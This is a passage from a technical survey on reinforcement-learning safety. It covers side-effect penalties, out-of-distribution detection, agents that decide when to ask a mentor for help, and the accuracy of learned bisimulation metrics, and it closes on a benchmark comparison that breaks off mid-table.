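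Attainable utility preservation doesn't raise an alarm at the wallpaper, even though its random rewards carry no information about which objects people value. Both terms of its penalty start from the same state, and the wallpaper is the same whether the robot drives or waits, so the wallpaper doesn't affect the difference between them. A novelty score instead compares the current state with a stored one. If it used the same random rewards, it would respond to new wallpaper as well as to a broken vase, because the rewards depend on the whole state. Attainable utility preservation avoids this trade-off between false alarms and missed side effects by measuring the effect of an action rather than how unfamiliar a state is.

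The penalty can't replace a novelty score, and in new states it may need one. A robot that has never encountered a vase may predict that driving through it changes nothing, so the penalty is zero. Overman and Bayati (2026) list further limitations in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. The agent has to compute the optimal values for all the auxiliary rewards, and the method provides no principled way to choose $\lambda$ to meet a safety target and no guarantee about how often violations occur. In Turner and colleagues' tests, agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached the goal.

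The penalty also covers only the agent's own abilities. A robot that parks in front of a staff exit may keep all of its own options while blocking the staff from leaving that way. *Be Considerate* (2021) looks at objectives that take other agents into account.

### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) start from a robot whose shortest path leads through a vase. They want it to go around, but an agent that makes an omelette should still be free to break eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward instead of forbidding irreversible actions. They measure the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ by $R(x;y) = e^{-d_{\text{SD}}(x,y)}$, where $d_{\text{SD}}$ is the successor distance. The simplest penalty is one minus the reachability of a baseline state, such as the state where the robot started. Breaking one vase makes that state unreachable and brings the maximum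 penalty of 1, so breaking a hundred vases adds nothing to the penalty. In one test, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal and could not undo the move in either direction. Agents with this penalty pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck, because moving it somewhere better would not have lowered the penalty.

Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states. With $b$ for the baseline state and $s$ for the current one, the penalty is

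$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(b;y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

Agents with this penalty took a longer path and left the box where they could still move it. The penalty grows with the amount of damage, but each further break adds less, which is not what people would want. Suppose there are many vases, each either intact or broken, and reachability is undiscounted. The first break makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. The second removes half of the remaining states and adds 0.25. The eleventh adds less than 0.0005, so after ten breaks the penalty gives the agent almost no reason to avoid another.

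The baseline is equally important. When Krakovna and colleagues compared states with the starting state, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. A novelty score based on temporal distance has the same weakness, since it also counts lasting changes that the agent didn't cause.

We can solve this problem by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but it isn't clear when the inaction should begin. If it begins at the start of the episode, an agent can have a reason to undo its own good work. In one test, agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it broke as it would have without them. If the inaction begins at the latest step, an agent can avoid a penalty for delayed damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that leaves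 a house with the door open, so that the wind knocks over a vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, and the agent has no incentive to go back and close it.

The 2020 paper also deals most directly with a reward that will change. Its agent earns an extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, where every state is equally likely to be the goal. To avoid interference, the extra reward counts only tasks that would also have been possible under a default policy. In deterministic environments, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The 2018 paper suggests giving more weight to the states people care about, but someone has to supply those weights.

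### Keeping whatever the agent can control

Distances defined without rewards can separate the vase from the wallpaper, because the robot can break the vase but can't change the wallpaper. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* favors features learned without rewards when the task may change, since they are meant to capture everything relevant to control, not only what one reward emphasizes. These features may still leave out the vase, just as the one-step features underlying Rudolph and colleagues' action-bisimulation can leave out a crate that the robot pushes.

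These distances also have the forklift problem. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the state into controllable and uncontrollable parts without using rewards, and uses only the controllable part to choose actions. According to the paper, this works for background pixels and noise but can't capture things that interfere with the task, such as an object that blocks the view.

Combining a control-based distance with a bisimulation metric looks more promising. If the robot raises an alarm when either distance is large, the exact versions can cover both the vase and the forklift while still ignoring the wallpaper. However, the control-based distance has to represent everything the robot can affect, not just enough to identify its last action. It would then register tire marks and dust, so the robot might call its mentor about a trail it had left itself. Neither distance would register smoke from another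 wing of the building if the smoke didn't affect the robot's movement or reward, even though people would want to know about it.

### Adding an alarm on generic features

A robot could also keep an ordinary alarm on generic image features as a backup, so that a hazard goes unnoticed only if both alarms miss it. The backup alarm requires no list of valuable objects, and it can detect smoke or a vase if they stand out in the features.

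But a robot that uses both alarms also gets all of the generic alarm's false alarms. Suppose the behavioral alarm wrongly flags 1% of trips and the generic alarm wrongly flags 10%. Together they wrongly flag between 10% and 11%. If one trip in 1,000 has a vase in the way, the mentor receives at least 100 false alarms for each useful warning. Even that assumes the generic alarm detects the vase, which may barely register, like the patch of ice in the camera image.

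### Flagging only shifts that hurt performance

Farid and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2021 and deliberately ignored every change that doesn't hurt the task. They define new environments as out-of-distribution only if the robot's policy has a higher expected cost there than in the training environments. The detector doesn't use a distance between states. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on a sample of environments, with costs between 0 and 1, and compute an upper bound $\bar{C}$ on its expected cost. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learned policy can do on new samples from the same source. It fails with probability at most $\delta$.
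2. Run the policy in $n$ new environments and record the average cost $\hat{C}$.
3. Raise an alarm if

$$\hat{C} - \bar{C} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} > 0$$

The square root allows for the chance that a small sample is unrepresentative. The probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta + \delta'$. A matching test, with its own error bound, classifies the environments as safe when the cost is clearly low enough. If neither test is conclusive, the detector returns "unknown".

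For a robot arm trained to grasp mugs, the bound $\bar{C}$ was 0.1, with each failed grasp counted as 1. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\delta' = 0.04$, the formula requires four failures in five attempts, or eight in 20, for an alarm. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm.

Another experiment used a simulated drone among obstacles that had been rearranged in a way that left the expected cost almost the same. Two standard detectors that use the policy's output scores flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the task-driven detectors flagged 0.1%. On a real drone, the task-driven detectors picked up strong wind from a fan, although the policy's depth images don't show wind. By the same logic, they could detect perfectly clear ice, which no distance on single camera images can do. When the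 gaps between obstacles were narrower, ten flights didn't provide enough evidence for them to raise an alarm.

The main drawback is that the robot has to fail before it gets a warning. The result also applies to a batch of environments, not to the robot's current state. Farid and colleagues suggested using predicted costs instead, and *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) turned to prediction soon afterward. Newer detectors for generative robot policies are designed to raise an alarm during a run, before the task has failed. But a warning based on predicted cost still depends on what the cost includes. If the cost doesn't include broken vases, a robot that breaks one on every trip is not out-of-distribution by Farid and colleagues' definition.

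## How would an agent use such a distance to decide when to ask for help?

Farid and colleagues' detector raises an alarm only after the robot has failed several times. A robot with a mentor can ask before it acts. In each state $s$, it finds the nearest state $x$ for which it already has the mentor's advice and compares the distance with a threshold $\varepsilon$:

- If $d(s,x) \le \varepsilon$, the robot does what the mentor advised in $x$.
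- Otherwise, it asks the mentor, follows the answer, and stores $s$ together with that answer.

Each answer makes the states around $s$ familiar, so the robot should need less help over time. Its safety depends on how well advice for one state works in another.

### When advice carries over

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the assumption behind this rule local generalization. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the assumption is that some constant $L$ satisfies

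$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(x))\big| \le L\,\|s - x\|$$

for all states $s$ and $x$. Both probabilities concern the current state $s$, and only the advice differs. With $L = 0.1$ and a distance of 0.2, following the advice for $x$ adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe on that step. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, because the agent only aims to be about as safe as the mentor. The agent never observes $\mu$. A robot that crosses a patch of ice without crashing doesn't find out how likely a crash was.

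The assumption fails if the distance is too crude. In a follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, two spots with very different risks can be close under a distance based on size alone.

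An exact bisimulation metric provides a version of local generalization. The bound on borrowing actions limits the loss in expected return to $2d(s,x)$, so the assumption holds for returns with $L = 2$ if the mentor is optimal. The follow-up instead requires that the advice for $s$ and the advice for $x$ lead from $s$ to nearly the same distribution over next states, as measured by total variation. Suppose the mentor passes a pillar on the left in one corridor and on the right in an identical one. The bisimulation distance between the corridors is zero and copying the advice loses no return, but the two actions lead to different next states. The follow-up's theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to a bisimulation metric.

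### Few mistakes, each of them small

If the robot borrows advice on each of $T$ steps, the total added risk can reach $TL\varepsilon$. For this total to shrink as $T$ grows, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink faster than $1/T$. But then even a one-dimensional corridor can contain more than $T$ states that are all more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so the robot could ask for help at every step.

Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that no algorithm avoids this problem without further assumptions. Their proof divides a line of states into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in any other, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Its small risks add up to near-certain catastrophe, although the mentor never causes one.

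To fix this, the agent also learns the mentor's policy. The 2024 paper assumes that this policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. At each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest stored state where the mentor chose that action. If that state is within $\varepsilon$ of the current one, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks for help. The learning algorithm limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the threshold limits the loss from each difference to $L\varepsilon$.

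The follow-up extends this to MDPs in which some states can never be left. For $T$ steps in an $n$-dimensional state space, it sets $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The number of questions and the shortfall in reward relative to the mentor then both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, but that share shrinks very slowly when $n$ is large. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 100,000 questions in two dimensions and 373,000 in six.

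The safety guarantee also takes effect slowly. In two dimensions, the bound on the total added risk of catastrophe is roughly $L\,v\,T^{-1/6}\log T$, where $v$ measures how flexible the class of policies is. With $L = v = 1$, the bound is about 0.3 at a trillion steps, but 1.4 at a million, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely this way, but it gives little assurance about a particular robot. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs exact distances between states.

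An agent can also decide when to ask for help without using a distance. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a mentor when it is too uncertain under a Bayesian prior over possible environments. The paper proves that the agent's own policy won't trigger an event that is simple to describe until a mentor has triggered it. A version that a computer could run remains future work.

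### Counting the questions

Under the basic rule, each question adds a state that is more than $\varepsilon$ from every stored state. The agent therefore can't ask more questions than the largest number of states in the space that are all more than $\varepsilon$ from each other.

Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003), in *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, used this argument to bound how long an agent needs to explore. A cover at resolution $\alpha$ is a set of points such that every point in the space is within $\alpha$ of at least one of them. A cover is minimal if removing any of its points would leave some point in the space uncovered. The covering number $N(\alpha)$ is the size of the largest minimal cover.

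In their algorithm the points are state-action pairs, and a pair counts as known once the agent has recorded $m$ experiences within $\alpha$ of it. If $m = 1$, every unknown pair the agent encounters is more than $\alpha$ from all earlier pairs. No two of these pairs can cover each other, so there are at most $N(\alpha)$ of them. For larger $m$, the limit is $mN(\alpha)$, which doesn't depend on the number of states, so the state space can be infinite.

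The choice of distance can make the covering number very small. Kakade and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent with a camera can predict what its actions would do anywhere it can see. They set the distance between two places to zero if each is visible from the other, and to infinity otherwise. The covering number is then the largest number of places that are all out of sight of one another. This distance violates the triangle inequality, which the counting argument doesn't require.

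Plaut and colleagues' agent can ask more often than the basic rule would, because it ignores stored states where the mentor chose an action other than the proposed one. If its proposal was wrong, it may ask again in almost the same place. The follow-up's bound therefore multiplies the covering term by the number of actions and adds the number of wrong proposals. The covering dimension describes how fast the covering number grows at finer resolutions. For agents that explore by themselves, Cao and Krishnamurthy later replaced it with a smaller quantity that depends only on the near-optimal actions.

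### A million questions or a hundred

Suppose six numbers describe the warehouse robot's state: its position, its speed, the color of the wallpaper, the lighting, the contents of the shelves and the grip of the floor. The designers believe that only position and speed matter. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals gives $10^6$ cells under a distance that depends on all six numbers, but only $10^2$ under one that depends only on position and speed. If the robot asks once per cell and each answer takes the mentor 30 seconds, the mentor would spend 347 days answering under the first distance and 50 minutes under the second. A robot that visits only some of the cells would ask less, but the first distance would still make it repeat its questions whenever the lighting or the shelves changed.

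Now suppose that grip matters after all, because the floor sometimes ices over.

| What the distance registers | Cells | Time to answer | Can it prompt a question about ice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six numbers | 1,000,000 | 347 days | Yes |
| Position and speed | 100 | 50 minutes | No |
| Position, speed and grip | 1,000 | 8.3 hours | Yes |

With the two-number distance, a robot that has received its 100 answers on dry floors never asks on ice, because each icy state is at distance zero from a dry one. Local generalization also fails for every $L$, since at distance zero it requires the dry-floor advice to be exactly as safe on ice as the right advice. Adding grip to the distance multiplies the number of questions by ten, but the total is still a thousandth of the original number. Dropping irrelevant factors reduces the number of questions so much that it may be practical to keep a few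 factors whose relevance is doubtful.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found what looks like a dropped factor in a trained network in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help. Any amount of help improved the results. But agents that asked when unsure which action to take mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. An anomaly detector on the agent's internal features did better, though only about as well as asking at random.

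To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks in the changed game to decide when to ask. The one that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The features apparently didn't represent the coin, because going right had always been enough to earn the reward during training.

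### From a tolerable loss to a threshold

When a distance bounds the loss from borrowing an action, the threshold follows from how much loss people will accept. Suppose the distance is an exact bisimulation metric, the stored advice is optimal, and the robot may lose at most $\ell$ in expected return. By the earlier bounds on borrowed actions, the threshold can be $\ell/2$ if the robot borrows only once. If it borrows at every step, the threshold is

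$$\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\ell}{2}$$

With $\ell = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold is 0.5 if the agent borrows a single action and 0.05 if it borrows actions for a whole trip. In a two-dimensional space, an agent with a threshold ten times smaller asks about 100 times as many questions.

*PAC Optimal Exploration in Continuous Space Markov Decision Processes* (Pazis and Parr, 2013) uses the same reasoning with other distances. It assumes that the optimal value of a state-action pair changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A pair counts as known if $L$ times the distance to its $k$-th nearest sample is no more than a tolerable error $\varepsilon_d$. This error adds at most $\varepsilon_d/(1-\gamma)$ to the limit on lost value.

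In practice, designers often guess $L$. Pazis and Parr tested their algorithm on a simulation of HIV treatment with six measurements per patient, and chose $L = 1000$ after trying several values. The algorithm found a good policy within 500 episodes, and performed similarly when they changed $L$ by several orders of magnitude. This suggests that exploration can tolerate a poor guess, but a loss guarantee requires an $L$ that is large enough. If the true $L$ is ten times larger than the designers assumed, the robot can lose ten times as much before it asks for help.

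### Calibrating a learned distance

A learned distance may not bound anything, and its units may be arbitrary. A threshold of 0.05 then has no fixed meaning, so designers have to choose the threshold from scores on recorded data.

Suppose they set aside 99 ordinary trips, compute the highest novelty score on each, and use the fifth-largest of these scores as the threshold. If the next trip comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm on that trip is at most 5%. They use whole trips because neighboring moments of one trip are too similar to count as separate evidence.

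This procedure controls false alarms but not missed hazards. A distance that ignores grip can meet the false-alarm target as easily as one that accounts for it. Trinh and colleagues set their thresholds at percentiles of the scores from the original game. When they used scores based on the agent's uncertainty about its action, a threshold meant to flag a given percentage of moments still flagged almost exactly that percentage after the coin had moved, so the scores barely reflected the change.

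The designers can estimate how often the robot misses hazards by having the mentor check a random sample of states that score below the threshold. If borrowed advice is safe in all 300 sampled states, the designers can be 95% confident that it is unsafe in fewer than 1% of such states. But this again applies only to the conditions they sampled, so a check done in summer would not cover ice in winter.

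Designers also can't tune the threshold on the changed conditions if they don't know what will change. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this problem. Agents train without contact with the expert, then must decide when to hand over control in changed environments.

### Exploring and deferring

Exploring agents can use the same distances to seek out unfamiliar actions. Pazis and Parr's agent adds $L$ times the distance to the values of nearby samples, which raises its estimates for unfamiliar actions. A cautious agent would subtract that amount. If a stored value is 8.1 and the correction is 0.3, the explorer assumes 8.4 and the cautious agent 7.8. Pazis and Parr acknowledge that exploration has drawbacks beyond lost reward. Each of their simulated episodes lasts two years, and a real system can't crash as often as their bounds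 allow.

Agents that explore and agents that ask for help both correct novelty scores that are too high. An exploring agent looks at the new wallpaper, finds nothing of interest and records the visit, after which the wallpaper no longer seems novel. An agent that asks for help asks about the wallpaper once and stores the answer.

Scores that are too low don't correct themselves in this way. An explorer may overlook a place worth visiting, but it usually loses only some reward. A deferring robot drives onto the ice with advice meant for dry floors, and because it doesn't ask, it gets no answer that could reveal the mistake. The mentor answers only in states that scored high, so a long record of useful answers is no evidence that the robot asks whenever it should.

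*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) combines exploration and caution for an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either runs an existing policy or abstains, which always earns zero. The policy works well at the center of the familiar region, and its reward falls by at most a known $L$ per unit of distance, so at distance $r$ it can lose at most $Lr$. The agent tries the policy within a limited radius, stops using it wherever the results are clearly bad, and always abstains farther out. This lets it discover that a state inside the radius is worse than it looked. But it learns nothing from abstaining, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can do well in general if all the states it encounters are far from the center.

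An agent that defers to a mentor can check its low novelty scores by sometimes asking for help at random. Plaut and colleagues' agent does this to keep learning the mentor's policy. In the follow-up paper, with a million steps in two dimensions, the agent asks at random on 10% of steps. Some of these steps are in familiar states, where the agent still takes the action it had already proposed.

Suppose instead that the warehouse robot follows the answers to its random questions, and that it has a one-in-five chance of crashing each time it crosses the ice using advice meant for a dry floor. If it asks at random 10% of the time, the chance that it asks about the ice before it crashes is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or about 36%. At 1%, the chance is about 5%. Even if it asked in time, the answer wouldn't correct the distance. The robot would have two conflicting pieces of advice stored at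 distance zero from each other, and it couldn't tell which one applies until it had an encoder that registers grip.

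## How accurately do neural networks learn these distances?

A threshold based on a tolerable loss is only as reliable as the distance it is applied to. A robot with a camera can't compute a bisimulation metric exactly, so researchers train neural networks to approximate one. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC).

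### How Deep Bisimulation for Control works

DBC trains an encoder $\phi$ so that the distance between two embeddings matches the on-policy bisimulation distance between the two observations. Since the true distance is unknown, the method builds a target from the metric's own equation. It draws two recorded steps from the replay buffer, with observations $x_1$ and $x_2$, actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. A learned transition model $\hat P$ predicts the next embeddings, and the encoder minimizes

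$$\Big(\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_1 - |r_1-r_2| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar\phi(x_1),a_1),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar\phi(x_2),a_2)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences and $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is related to the 1-Wasserstein distance. The bars mean that the target is held fixed while training adjusts the embeddings on the left.

Suppose two embeddings are 3 apart, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the predicted next embeddings are 4 apart. At a discount of 0.9, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$, so the update moves the embeddings farther apart. The target changes during training because it depends on the current encoder. Training a network on targets computed from its own estimates is called bootstrapping.

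Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with moving shapes or natural videos in the background, and on a highway driving task. In the driving task, the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. Ignoring the weather is fine if it changes only the view, but on a real road rain also makes braking harder.

### Four departures from the theory

DBC's transition model predicts a Gaussian distribution over next embeddings, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two such Gaussians is $\sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \|\sigma_1-\sigma_2\|^2}$, which is much easier to compute than the 1-Wasserstein distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance averages squared distances and then takes the root, so it is never smaller than the 1-Wasserstein distance. If one state always leads to a good outcome, and another leads to that same outcome 99%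 of the time and to a bad outcome a distance $L$ away 1% of the time, the 1-Wasserstein distance is $0.01L$ and the 2-Wasserstein distance is $0.1L$.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the value difference bound still holds after this change, provided that the new equation has a unique solution. They show uniqueness when the environment and the policy are deterministic, and assume it otherwise. The assumption holds for finite MDPs. If two guesses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair of states, their 2-Wasserstein costs also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the earlier contraction argument still applies.

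The Gaussian assumption causes worse errors. Suppose embeddings are single numbers. One state leads to −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and another leads to 0 with probability 3/4 and to −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the formula gives a distance of zero, even though only the second state can lead to −2 or 2. The bound can fail in such cases.

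**Mismatched norms.** DBC measures the distance between current embeddings by the sum of absolute differences, but the distance between next embeddings by the Euclidean distance. Recall states $x$ and $s$, which earn 1 and 0.8 forever and are worth 10 and 8 at a discount of 0.9. If their embeddings differ in only one coordinate, the two norms agree and the distance is 2, as it should be. If the difference is spread evenly over 50 coordinates, the sum of absolute differences is $\sqrt{50}$ times the Euclidean distance, and the equation gives

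$$d = 0.2 + \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{50}}\, d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \approx 0.23$$

Both arrangements reduce the loss to zero for this pair, but the second puts the states far closer together than their values allow. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong therefore use the same norm in both places.

The published code departs further from the theory. According to Luo and colleagues, it uses a Huber distance for both embeddings and rewards. This distance halves the square of any difference below 1 and subtracts 0.5 from larger ones, so a reward difference of 0.2 counts as 0.02. Even if everything else were exact, $x$ and $s$ would be only 0.2 apart. The Huber distance also violates the triangle inequality, since 0 and 1 are 0.5 apart, as are 1 and 2, but 0 and 2 are 1.5 apart.

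**A learned transition model.** Let $\mathcal{E}_P$ be the largest 1-Wasserstein distance, over all states, between the true and predicted next-state distributions. Let $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ be the largest error the encoder makes in fitting the distances that follow from the learned model. With exact rewards and the 1-Wasserstein distance, the results of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong imply

$$|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(x)| \le \|\phi(s)-\phi(x)\| + \mathcal{E}_\phi + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathcal{E}_P$$

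At a discount of 0.99, the multiplier on the model error is 198, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted next states adds about 2 to the limit on the difference in value. A weight of $c_T = 0.5$ on future differences would reduce the multiplier to 2, which may be part of why small weights worked well in training. But it would also bring back the large penalty for ignoring the distant future.

This formula gives the missing error term $\eta$ from the discussion of the exact metric, but an agent can't calculate it because the maximum in $\mathcal{E}_P$ covers every state, including icy ones where the robot has never driven.

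Like the sampled MICo update, DBC compares two individual rewards from the replay buffer instead of two average rewards. If those rewards came from the current policy, this would only loosen the bound.

It can also train the encoder to keep irrelevant details. If the robot picks each turn half the time at the junction where turning left earns 11 and turning right earns −9, the rewards from two visits differ by 10 on average. If the wallpaper changed between visits, the loss pushes the two embeddings apart, and the encoder can separate them by representing the wallpaper.

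RAP, a method that Chen and Pan published in 2022, corrects the gap with the identity

$$|R_\pi(x_1)-R_\pi(x_2)|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-r_2)^2\big] - \text{Var}(r_1) - \text{Var}(r_2)$$

For two visits to the junction, the average squared difference is 200 and each variance is 100, so the corrected gap is zero. *Approximated Behavioral Metric-based State Projection for Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar distance to train encoders for several agents, and describes its reward term as free of any approximation gap. This would be true of RAP only if its variances were exact. In practice, another network estimates them, and overestimating them makes the distance too small.

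### Embedding explosion

Bootstrapping can also make the embeddings grow without limit. Suppose the transition model predicts next embeddings that are 5% farther apart than the current ones. At a discount of 0.99, each round of fitting multiplies the distances by about 1.04, even if the states' rewards don't differ. After 100 rounds, the distances are about 48 times as large. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding explosion.

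True distances can't grow this way. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two states, the metric's equation gives $D \le c_R(R_{\max}-R_{\min}) + c_T D$, so

$$D \le \frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.99$, no two states can be more than 100 apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong enforce this limit by shrinking any embedding longer than 50, half the limit, and restricting the model's predictions in the same way. They prove that if the predictions stay inside the allowed space, the learned model has exactly one on-policy metric, and its distances stay within the limit.

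One test of the constraint used Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, with the range of rewarded angles shrunk to 1% of its usual size. DBC's embeddings exploded and its performance collapsed, while the constrained version reached the maximum return. Some constrained runs still ended with every embedding close to the maximum length, so the constraint doesn't guarantee accurate distances. A fixed alarm threshold would be useless with exploding embeddings, because every new state would eventually exceed it.

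### Representation collapse

The opposite failure is representation collapse, in which the encoder maps different states to nearly the same point. It tends to happen when rewards are rare. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *BILE*, an exploration method from 2025, give a formula for the average distance between two random states:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_\pi(s_i,s_j)\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[|r_i-r_j|\big]$$

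Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had proved a version with general weights four years earlier, with $c_R/(1-c_T)$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The formula assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the two states are drawn independently from a stationary distribution, in which the agent's probability of being in each state stays the same from step to step. The next states then follow the same distribution as the current ones, so the average distance equals the average reward difference plus $\gamma$ times the average distance.

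Suppose the warehouse robot drives a fixed loop of 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 1 for its one delivery per lap. Two random moments differ in reward only if exactly one of them is the delivery, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.002. At a discount of 0.99, the average distance is about 0.2, while the largest possible distance is 100.

Wang and colleagues conclude that with sparse rewards the embedding collapses to a constant. The formula doesn't imply a complete collapse, since the average distance is 0.2, not zero. On this loop, two different places that are $i$ and $j$ steps before the delivery are about $\gamma^i + \gamma^j$ apart. The delivery point and the place just before it are 1.99 apart, which a network could easily learn. But the 700 places that are at least 300 steps from the next delivery all lie within 0.1 of one another. A network with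 errors of about that size can't tell them apart, so most of the building would look like a single place.

The untrained robot earns zero reward everywhere, so even its exact on-policy distances are all zero. Those distances are correct for its current policy, but the policy chooses actions using the embeddings trained to match them. If the encoder collapses, the robot can't act differently in different places, so it may never find the reward that would separate the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof for DBC avoids this problem by assuming that the policy keeps improving, which Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong consider too strong an assumption.

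Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong combine the length constraint with two other remedies. The first is a curiosity reward for prediction errors, which keeps the rewards from all being the same. The second trains the embedding to predict the agent's actions. In a noisy version of MountainCar, no method without the curiosity reward solved the task, and DBC with the curiosity reward but without the constraint was unstable. Using both the reward and the constraint solved the task, and predicting actions made learning faster and more stable. BILE also adds prediction errors to its reward term. With prediction errors in the reward, the distance partly measures how predictable a state has been and shrinks as the predictions improve, so a threshold in units of the task's reward no longer has its original meaning.

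When transitions are deterministic, designers can use the average-distance formula to check a trained encoder. In one Cartpole experiment with $c_T = 0.5$, the ratio of the average learned distance to the average reward difference settled at the predicted value. This is encouraging, but an encoder can have the right average and still get the distances between individual states wrong.

### Five methods in 370 configurations

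Most papers on learned behavioral distances judge them by the agent's return. An agent can get a higher return for many reasons, such as an extra loss or a different network, so this is weak evidence that the distance is accurate. Luo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of five methods, whose published code differs as follows:

| Method | Distance between embeddings | Reward term | Next states | Other predictions it learns |
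|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | Huber | Huber | Gaussian model | Rewards and next embeddings |
| DBC with bounded embeddings | Huber | Huber | Deterministic model | Rewards and next embeddings |
| MICo | Based on angles and lengths | Absolute difference | Recorded | None |
| RAP | Based on angles and lengths | Corrected for variance | Gaussian model | Rewards and next embeddings |
| SimSR | Cosine | Absolute difference | Sampled from a model | Next embeddings |

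SimSR (Zang et al., 2022) scales every embedding to length 1 and measures distance by comparing directions. Its distances therefore lie between 0 and 2, while true distances can reach 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. SimSR's distances might still rank states correctly, but they can't bound differences in value unless the rewards are small enough.

The two baselines, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DeepMDP, had no metric loss. SAC is a standard learning algorithm that all the other agents in the study also used. DeepMDP adds two losses to SAC, one for predicting the reward and one for predicting the next embedding. The second is called self-prediction because the network predicts its own future output.

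The tasks came from the DeepMind Control suite, a collection of simulated robots. In 20 tasks the agent received physical measurements, such as joint angles, and random numbers as distractions. In 14 tasks it received images whose backgrounds were plain or showed photographs, videos or random pixels. Varying the kind and amount of noise brought the total to 370 configurations. Each was run with 12 random seeds if it used measurements and 5 if it used images.

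SimSR did best on most tasks with measurements as input, and RAP did best on most of those with images. DBC consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP were strong throughout, although earlier papers had often left them out of comparisons. A smaller 2021 study by Tomar and colleagues had also found that predicting rewards and next embeddings worked better than DBC.

The successes of RAP and SimSR are weak evidence that metric learning itself helps. RAP's published settings put a weight of one millionth on the angle between embeddings, which, as Luo and colleagues point out, almost disables metric learning. SimSR did well on noisy measurements largely because of self-prediction and normalization. To test normalization, Luo and colleagues gave the other methods layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in each embedding to a common average and spread. The table gives returns out of 1,000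 on four of the harder tasks, with 32 distracting numbers whose standard deviation was 8.

| Task | DBC | DBC, normalized | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalized | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 24 | 343 | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Quadruped, run | 220 | 291 | 381 | 891 | 847 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 98 | 96 | 168 | 926 | 885 |
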